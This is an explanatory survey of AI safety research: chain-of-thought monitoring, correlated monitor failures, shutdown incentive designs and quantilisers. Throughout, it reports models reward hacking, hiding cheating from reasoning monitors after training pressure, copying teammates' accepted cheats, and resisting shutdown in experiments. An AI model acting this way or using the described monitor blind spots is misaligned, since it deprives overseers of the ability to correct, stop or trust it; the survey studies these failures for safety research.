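Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the transformer, which passes information through a fixed number of layers, from early to late, to produce each word or part of a word. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model has already written, so that text serves as the model's working memory. Suppose a model has 100 layers and a task takes 1,000 calculation steps, each needing the result of the one before. If each layer can do at most one step, the model has to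 write down intermediate results at least nine times.

A model that needs this memory for a dangerous plan must therefore write something about its calculations in the text. Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, as distinct from a propensity to do so, which a model might lose or suppress. Necessity is a better basis for a guarantee because it does not depend on the model's cooperation.

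There is some evidence that a weak monitor does better when it can read the stronger system's reasoning. A stated plan to cheat is easier to recognise than the cheat itself in a long program. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger o3-mini for reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Reading o3-mini's reasoning was far more effective than looking only at its actions and outputs.

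Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a task, people may not be able to understand the text. Models have so far mostly used words with their normal meanings because they learned from human writing, but further training may change this. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking whether a reader can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer (coverage).

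Chain-of-thought monitoring also offers less assurance as models improve, because it can be relied on only for tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. A more capable model can do more in its internal calculations, so fewer dangerous tasks will leave a written record. Some researchers are also developing models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for tests of which dangerous abilities a model has without its chain of thought. These tests would have to be repeated for every new model.

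### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

A model may need to write out its reasoning and still leave out an important influence on its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. They removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis.

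Let $p_1$ be the share of correct answers with the fact and $p_0$ the share without it. At least this fraction of the correct answers must then have depended on the fact:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If a model is right 50% of the time when it is given the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it isn't, R is 20%. The influence of sex should then appear in its reasoning for at least 20% of the correct answers.

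Bürger and colleagues counted only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without writing any reasoning. In the model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry came through the written reasoning, as a slight bias that no sentence stated. The researchers checked whether the model had instead done the difficult part in writing and added the fact silently at the end. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact and supplied the fact just as the model settled on an answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

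This is a serious problem for explaining why a model reached a decision, but it may matter less for detecting a long plan. The researchers suggest that reasoning becomes readable again when a model has to spend many consecutive steps mainly on the thing the monitor is looking for. A model planning a complicated theft probably has to write its plan down, while one that slightly favours a supplier might never mention it. An earlier experiment by Scott Emmons and colleagues, which probably met this condition, found that monitoring worked almost perfectly. The evidence is still thin, because the new tests used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones.

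### What happened when training penalised the reasoning

Developers can also spoil this kind of monitoring by penalising a model when the monitor finds it planning to cheat. The model may then stop cheating, or it may keep cheating and just stop writing about it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

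If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones among them increased from about 11 to 46. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the cheating got worse.

The run was not part of any production model, and one small run cannot establish how large the effect usually is. But in a comparable Google run, where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. OpenAI had similarly found that training against a monitor of the reasoning helped when the pressure was light, but that under strong pressure the agents kept cheating and hid their intent, as Vaid recounts in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026).

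In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Any developer can adopt this rule, however capable its models are, but it may not be enough. Korbak and colleagues point out that rewards for good-looking answers can also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. If developers repeatedly use a monitor to find cheating and then change the training to remove it, they may end up selecting models whose cheating the monitor misses.

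A model may also be able to control its reasoning without any such training. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than all current models. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

### Do several monitors fail separately?

As with proof checkers, adding monitors helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest, because their mistakes may not be independent. Copies of the same model will often make the same mistakes, and different models may influence one another if they share their work.

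Vaid tested how agents influence each other in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only with a forbidden trick. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. In one model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% cheated after seeing only honest work.

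These agents were workers, so the study bears on monitors only by analogy. But the same thing could happen to a panel of monitors that read each other's verdicts. Suppose each of five monitors misses 4% of harmful actions in normal conditions and 94% after seeing another monitor approve something similar. Suppose also that this affects the whole panel in one case out of ten. Each monitor then misses 13% of harmful actions on average, and all five miss the same one in about 7% of cases. That is roughly 2,000 times as often as if their errors were independent, when all five would miss a harmful action about once in 27,000 cases.

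Keeping the monitors apart would remove this source of shared error. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Using different models may also help. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat. But different models may have learned the same blind spots from similar training data.

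One of the experiments added an AI reviewer that read the agents' code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

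## Can incentives keep a more capable system willing to be shut down?

Incentive designs are meant to leave a system with nothing to gain by resisting shutdown, so that nobody needs a barrier strong enough to hold it. Shields, sandboxes and monitors, by contrast, have to work even against a system that is trying to get past them.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. Such a system lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and any new systems it builds are corrigible too. The paper compares restraining a system that has an incentive to resist correction to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, when it would be better to fix the heating.

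A theorem about incentives covers fewer policies than a theorem about shields, because its class Π contains only the policies of systems that pursue the goal specified in the design. Within that class, a better planner still gains nothing by resisting shutdown, so greater capability need not be a threat.

### Why an ordinary goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot earns 10 points for fetching coffee, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 8 points if it leaves the switch alone, and 9 if it disables the switch for a 1-point penalty. Even without a survival instinct, the robot will prefer to disable the switch if it notices that it can.

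Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that agents may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that outweigh the benefit of staying on. A request to stop is also evidence that something has gone wrong. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people could likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop.

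This is a fair objection to the claim that almost any agent will resist being shut down, but it requires the agent to care enough about people's wishes. A penalty of 5 points for disabling the switch would stop the coffee robot from doing so, but not if the task were worth 100 points. The robot would then expect 94 points if it disabled the switch and 80 if it didn't. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites an argument by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon that the penalty should be infinitely larger than the value of any task. Soares and colleagues add that penalties for deception encourage an agent to look for ways of influencing people that the penalties don't cover.

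### Deferring to a human who knows better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has an incentive to keep its off switch. Its goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

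Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. The human knows which value is correct.

| Robot's choice | Payoff if the action helps | Payoff if it harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | +6 |

Waiting is best because the human will stop the action only if it is harmful. If U is the action's value to the human, the gain from waiting, compared with the robot's next best choice, is

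$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\ \ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\}$$

In the example, this is the smaller of 6 and 4. If the human always chooses correctly, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

But the gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose the robot thinks the chance that the action is harmful is q, where q is below one half. With the payoffs above, the gain is 10q, which falls from 4 at q = 40% to 0.1 at q = 1%, and to zero when the robot is certain. A robot therefore gradually loses its reason to wait as it gets better at working out what people want.

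If the human sometimes makes mistakes, waiting can be worse than acting. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The gain from waiting is then 10(q − e), so the robot waits only if it thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. If the human is wrong 5% of the time and the robot puts its own chance of error at 1%, the robot does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

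The off-switch game gives no guarantee that holds at every level of capability, because it works only if the robot trusts the human's judgement more than its own, which becomes less likely as the robot improves. People need the switch most when the robot is confident and wrong, and then it has no reason to leave the switch working. This is a problem even if a robot that really does know better should go ahead.

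The Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of fully updated deference, meaning that an AI has no further reason to defer once it has learned all it can about what people want. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. In a similar example from Soares and colleagues, an agent aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

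Designers could keep a robot uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also point out that the robot in their game can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself whether to stop.

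### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and shows that an AI whose only goal is to help may then have reason to disable the switch, even if the human is perfectly rational.

For example, suppose an AI assistant could install an update on someone's computer. The AI knows whether the update supports old computers, and the owner knows whether the computer is old. Neither can see what the other knows, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of installing the update.

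| | New computer | Old computer |
|---|---|---|
| Update supports old computers | +5 | +1 |
| Update does not | +5 | −10 |

If the AI always asks first, the owner of an old computer will refuse, because installing would be worth −4.5 on average. Asking is then worth 2.5 on average, since only owners of new computers agree. But when the AI knows that the update supports old computers, installing it without asking is worth 3, so an AI that wants the best for the owner would not ask.

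In this example, the AI could tell the owner what it knows. A much more capable system may know things it cannot explain in a way people can check, so such cases may become more common as the capability gap grows.

### Making the system indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it has no reason to take control of either.

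Soares and colleagues studied this idea with a simple shutdown button. They wanted an agent that does its job but shuts down when someone presses the button. It should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and it should build only agents that also obey shutdown commands.

Giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down works only if the amount is exactly right. Suppose the agent's task is worth 10 points, the chance that someone presses the button is 50%, and the agent can prevent this by giving up 1 point. With a shutdown reward of 5, the agent expects 7.5 points if it does nothing and 9 if it prevents the press. With a reward of 15, it gains if someone presses the button, and might do something harmful to make them. With a reward of 10, it leaves the button alone, but if it later learns that its task is worth 20, the reward is too small and it again has a reason to prevent the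 press.

Armstrong's method adjusts the reward as the agent's expectations change. Let $U_N$ be the agent's score for normal work and $U_S$ its score for shutting down properly. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives $U_S$ plus a correction:

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

The correction makes the two cases equally good on average. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will then shut down when someone presses the button, and will not give up any $U_N$ to make pressing more or less likely. This holds no matter how easily the agent could disable the button. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if nobody ever will.

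That last property causes two failures. The first concerns machines and agents that the system builds. Suppose the system is writing software for construction machinery and could spend an extra minute making the machines stop when someone presses the button. That minute is wasted if nobody will ever press the button, so the system skips the work. A large penalty in $U_S$ for machines that keep running makes no difference, because the correction fully offsets it.

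The agent can also gain by arranging for bad news to trigger its own shutdown. Suppose it will earn 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might plan to do something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

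Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve the coin problem. The problem with the machinery looked harder, because the method depends on the refund. They also noted that nobody had properly defined shutdown for a system in the middle of a task such as putting up a building. Stopping every crane at once might be dangerous, but taking the building down could require the system to keep running for days.

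### Not comparing lives of different lengths

Indifference is fragile because any small improvement to one option breaks the tie. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed preferences without this weakness, which *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) compares to preferences about ice cream. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and still do so if the mint comes with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

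POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random.

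In practice an agent rarely knows when it will be shut down, so each of its options gives some probability to many different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. Let X and Y be options that give positive probability to the same finite set L of lengths, and let $u(X \mid l)$ be how well X turns out if the length is l. Adding up these values gives each option a total:

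$$T(X) = \sum_{l\in L}u(X\mid l)$$

Between two such options, the agent always chooses the one with the higher total. The formula does not include the probabilities of the lengths, so the agent has no reason to change those probabilities.

A test question in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect. A model is writing a speech and faces a 60% chance of early shutdown and a 40% chance of late shutdown. The speech will score 4 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The model can spend time changing the chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores would then drop to 3 and 8. An agent that maximises its average score will do this, because the average rises from 6 to 6.5. A Neutrality+ agent leaves the chances alone, because it compares the unweighted totals, and 4 + 9 = 13 is higher than 3 + 8 = 11.

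The theorem does not require the agent to have good goals. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it satisfies Neutrality+, it will not give up any paperclips to delay its shutdown, even if it could easily delay it. This result comes closer to capability-independence than the off-switch game does, because the agent's reason not to resist does not weaken as it learns more.

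However, the rule applies only when the agent would have to give something up to resist shutdown. If it can delay shutdown without giving anything up, it may do so at random. If copying itself to another server helps with its work, it has a reason to make the copy, even if the copy also makes it harder to shut down. An agent that is neutral about its own shutdown may still build agents that are not neutral about theirs.

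Another objection is that agents with incomplete preferences can lose out in a series of trades. An agent that has mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than mint with chips. A capable agent might notice this and complete its preferences, which would bring back a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the agent can instead stick to a plan, such as never accepting plain mint after giving up mint with chips. This shows that a capable agent can keep incomplete preferences, but it doesn't show that the agent will do so.

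### Training agents not to care about length

Cullen and colleagues trained agents towards POST with a method called DReST. An agent repeats the same task many times and earns less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. On run i, the reward for collecting a coin worth c is

$$r = \lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first run was long. On the second run, choosing long again multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while choosing short multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent cannot remember its earlier runs, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as possible.

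The researchers first trained small agents to collect coins in grid worlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. On new grids, these agents varied the length of their runs, while ordinary agents did not. Depending on the training algorithm, they also collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available at their chosen run length than ordinary agents did.

The newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 questions with fixed lengths, then tested them on 500 questions like the one about the speech. In these test questions, delaying shutdown raised the average score but lowered the score for each length.

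| Model | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown, before → after training | Share of questions where paying was the likeliest choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% → 29.7% | 59.4% → 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8% → 22.7% | 53.0% → 0% |

The training clearly carried over to a new kind of question, but a Neutrality+ agent would never pay. A model with a 29.7% chance of paying each time has a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten independent trials. This would fall a lot if the model always gave its most likely answer. In an earlier test with a smaller Llama model, where delaying shutdown meant influencing a human overseer, training reduced the rate from 91% to 47%. All of these are small models choosing from lists of options, so the results are only weak evidence about a strong agent that invents its own options.

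Thorstad argues that POST greatly reduces what an agent achieves, and that the researchers' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares an agent only with the best possible result for a run of the same length. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 1,000. An agent that chooses each half the time gets a perfect score but collects about 500 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would collect 1,000. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference and cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful when each option leaves every run length possible, but they have not yet tested this.

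### A system whose goal is to be switched off

The previous designs try to stop an agent from caring about shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* instead proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. Its design places the AI in the inner of two nested boxes, with the shutdown button outside that inner box. A weak AI cannot get out to reach the button, so it does the useful work. An AI strong enough to be dangerous should get out and press the button, which warns its developers.

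*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 design by Martin and colleagues for an agent that shuts down immediately if it can. Such an agent would be useless without the boxes.

The inner box needs an easy way out for every dangerous ability. To catch an AI that gains unrestricted internet access, the designers could set up a web page that shuts it down when it visits. To catch one that could manipulate people, they could include puzzles about what other people are thinking, since solving these should be easier than manipulating someone. A more capable AI is more likely to find a way to the shutdown button, so greater capability makes this safeguard more effective.

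The informal theorem that developers will never create a dangerous AI describes each AI by a capability vector, a list of numbers for its different abilities. It assumes that for every dangerous vector $\vec c$ there is a vector $\vec a$, lower in every ability, such that:

- (a) an AI with at least the abilities in $\vec a$ can escape the inner box;
- (b) before trying anything more powerful, developers finish testing an AI with some vector $\vec b$ between $\vec a$ and $\vec c$;
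- (c) that AI immediately escapes and presses the button;
- (d) the developers then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

If developers ever created an AI with vector $\vec c$, they would already have tested one with vector $\vec b$. That AI would have pressed the button, and the developers would have stopped.

Assumption (a) fails if the designers overlook a dangerous ability. Suppose an AI scores 2 for hacking and 9 for persuasion, and getting out of the inner box requires a hacking score of 5. Neither this AI nor any weaker one can get out, but this AI may be able to manipulate its users.

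Assumption (b) fails if capability jumps past the intermediate levels. The leap from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardened test network suggests this could happen.

Assumption (c) requires the AI to press the button without doing anything else first. It might instead finish its second task, or try to prevent anyone from switching it back on. It might help similar AIs to shut down, in the hope that they would do the same for it. An AI that could not escape might threaten people to make them switch it off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* also considers an AI that people have come to depend on and that one day finds a way out. To make this less likely, the paper suggests puzzles where "either you get it right away or you never will".

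Assumption (d), as written, is probably the weakest. It requires developers to stop creating stronger AI after a single alarm, even though a nearly dangerous system may also be very valuable. In July 2026, OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests within days of an outage its own agents had caused. An alarm would still be useful if it led only to a pause and an investigation, but if (c) fails, there may be no alarm at all.

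### The incentive has to come out of training

All these designs assume that training gives the system the intended incentive. The off-switch game needs a robot that aims for what is best for the human. The other designs need the exact correction term, a lack of preference between lengths, or the goal of being shut down. Developers cannot write these directly into a language model, so they reward behaviour and hope that the model learns the intended goal.

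*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that incentives can keep a more capable system willing to be shut down. Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent in a situation that never came up in training, where it can either shut down or go to a state it can keep returning to. If its learned rewards favor shutdown, swapping the rewards for these two outcomes will make an agent that cares enough about the future avoid shutdown, because it can collect the higher reward repeatedly. Both sets of rewards fit the training equally well, since neither outcome occurred in it.

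Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn either set. Thorstad considers this implausible, because models learn general ideas and apply them to new cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Turner and colleagues had earlier argued from what most rearrangements of an agent's values would lead to, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection that this is little evidence of what the agent will do. These objections make resistance look less likely, but they do not guarantee that a model has learned the right idea about shutdown.

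Experiments from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. Thorstad describes one by Schlatter and colleagues, in which models solving maths problems learned that they were about to be shut down. The three most capable of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling them to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the instructions also explained how to shut down. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

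In a broader test, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026, *ShutdownMod*) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and let seven models check whether each request was genuine. Across 63,000 trials, the overall rate of non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the type of work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of trials in any setting, but Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% in one. Some models continued even after confirming that a request was genuine, often to finish the task.

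When Fable 5 had no means of checking requests, its non-compliance rate in one setting rose from 0% to 23%. But obeying every request is also risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake shutdown requests hidden in files, while Fable 5 stopped for only one.

Resistance to shutdown did not follow a simple trend with capability across these two studies. The strongest models resisted most in the maths experiment, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were among the most compliant in *ShutdownMod*. Training and instructions evidently matter greatly. But high compliance does not show that a model has no reason to resist. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would count as fully compliant. They also tested only whether models would resist to finish tasks people had given them, not to pursue goals of their own they might have picked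 up in training.

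## Does limiting how hard a system optimises give a lasting bound?

If developers cannot be sure that training gives a system the right goal, they can try to limit how hard it pursues a wrong one. A system that pursues a slightly wrong goal weakly often does little harm. Researchers have designed systems that pick a good action instead of the best one, or that plan only a short way ahead, and have proved theorems about some of these designs.

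### Why a better optimiser can do worse

Developers usually train a system on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what they really want. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes such a score as a mix of true quality t and a spurious feature s that raters happen to reward:

$$r = w\,t + (1-w)\,s$$

Suppose accuracy makes up 70% of the score and a confident tone 30%. A hesitant answer with an accuracy of 0.8 scores 0.56, and a confident one with an accuracy of 0.6 scores 0.72. Picking between them at random gives an average accuracy of 0.7, while always picking the higher-scoring answer gives an accuracy of 0.6. This happens even though the more accurate of two answers in the same tone always scores higher.

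Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether stronger agents exploit errors in their reward functions more. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward. The true reward fell as the networks grew in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

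One of the sudden drops came in a task where cars had to merge onto a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. If 18 cars drive at 100 km/h and two stand still, the average speed is 90 km/h, which is higher than if all 20 drove at 80. But the people in the two stopped cars never finish their commutes. Tests on the small networks would have given little warning of this.

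The other four rewards caused no such drop. In the Atari game, for instance, the reward was for keeping a plane alive without shooting, and better pilots also earned higher ordinary scores because they flew further. Greater capability does damage only where the proxy and the real goal diverge.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Asking people to check every result is expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers against a small model and scored them with the large one.

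One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n increased, the true score first rose and then fell, following

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the system's choices have moved from those it made before optimisation. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the true score peaks when n is about 150, and the whole gain is lost by the time n reaches 24 million. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000.

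They also compared two sizes of the language model being optimised, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The true score peaked at almost the same distance d for both, and the larger model exploited the proxy's errors no more than the smaller one did. Two sizes are not much evidence, but the result suggests that the damage depends on how much selection the developers apply, which they can control.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in training methods that have no separate reward model. More preference data delays the fall, but Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for this effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. A developer therefore can't look up how much optimisation a given dataset allows before the fall begins.

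Much stronger systems sometimes pursue a high score in ways nobody wanted, as in the attack on Hugging Face, but they don't always do so. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 kept reporting the faulty test.

### Choosing at random from the best few per cent

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called the quantiliser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and a system that maximises its score.

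A quantiliser needs a base distribution D over actions, such as how likely a careful person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to D. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, its choice narrows to whichever of the person's possible actions has the highest score.

Let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. Nobody has to know what c is, but it must never be negative. Discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If Q is the quantiliser's distribution, then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, and so

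$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}$$

If the person's actions have an average hidden cost of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's average cost is at most 0.1.

The cost can be that high. Suppose the person is equally likely to take any of 10,000 actions, and ten of them cause a disaster, which we count as a cost of 1. If the proxy wrongly ranks those ten highest, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks from the top 100 actions and causes a disaster 10% of the time. With q = 0.001, it picks only from those ten, so disaster is certain and the bound is 1. For smaller values of q, the bound is above 1 and no longer limits the probability of disaster, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero.

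The proof doesn't depend on how the system ranks the actions. Even if an adversary chose the ranking, the average cost would be at most 0.1. The theorem therefore holds for a system of any capability, as the theorem about shields does. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher proxy score.

Developers of language models often use a looser limit, a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, which gives no comparable bound. Suppose the original model takes some action once in a million times, and the action causes 1,000 units of harm, adding 0.001 to the average harm. A new model that takes this action 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence of only about 1.1, compared with 4.6 for a quantiliser with q = 0.01, but the action now adds 100 to the average harm. The quantiliser can't do this, because it limits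 how much more likely each action becomes. Carey (2019) warns in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that methods which maximise a weighted sum of reward and imitation can cause arbitrarily large losses.

Best-of-n sampling has the same bound as a quantiliser. It can only choose an action that is among the n samples, so no action becomes more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. The average harm from the best of 100 samples is therefore at most 100 times the average harm from one sample. Best-of-n sampling is easy to do with a language model, and *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests using a model that has not yet had any reinforcement learning as the base distribution.

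### What the base distribution has to be like

The bound is only as good as the evidence that the base distribution is safe. To be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 leads to disaster, someone would have to observe about 3,000 actions and see no disasters. With q = 0.01, that would show only that the quantiliser's risk is below 10%. Getting its risk below 0.1% would take about 300,000 observations, and the observers would have to recognise every disaster. If the developers switch to a more capable language model as the base, they have to repeat the observations.

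The base distribution must also stay the same once the quantiliser is in use. An example from the discussion under *When to use quantilization* is hiring a teacher at random from those whose pupils have the best test scores. This works if only a few teachers inflate the scores by teaching to the test. If all of them start teaching to the test in response to the rule, there may be no limit on how misleading the scores are.

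The proof also requires every hidden effect to be a cost. Suppose half of a person's actions do unnoticed harm of 100 and the other half do unnoticed good of 100, so the average is zero. A quantiliser may keep only the harmful half, which raises the average harm to 100. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where the hidden benefits have a known upper limit. He also proves that if hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

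As with shields, repeated use weakens the bound. Over ten decisions, a limit of 0.1 for each adds up to 1. The bound weakens more when a disaster takes a sequence of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and a person takes each with a probability of 1%, so that the person causes the disaster once in a million attempts. A system that quantilises each step separately with q = 0.01 could take all three with certainty.

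Designers can avoid this by having the system choose once from a distribution over whole policies. The factor of 1/q then covers everything the system does, but the system gains less because it makes only one choice from the top 1% in the entire run. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for computing such policies.

A system that only has to do well enough might still build another system that maximises without limit. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will rarely do this if the base distribution rarely does. If a careful person would build such a system once in a billion times, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 would build one at most once in ten million times.

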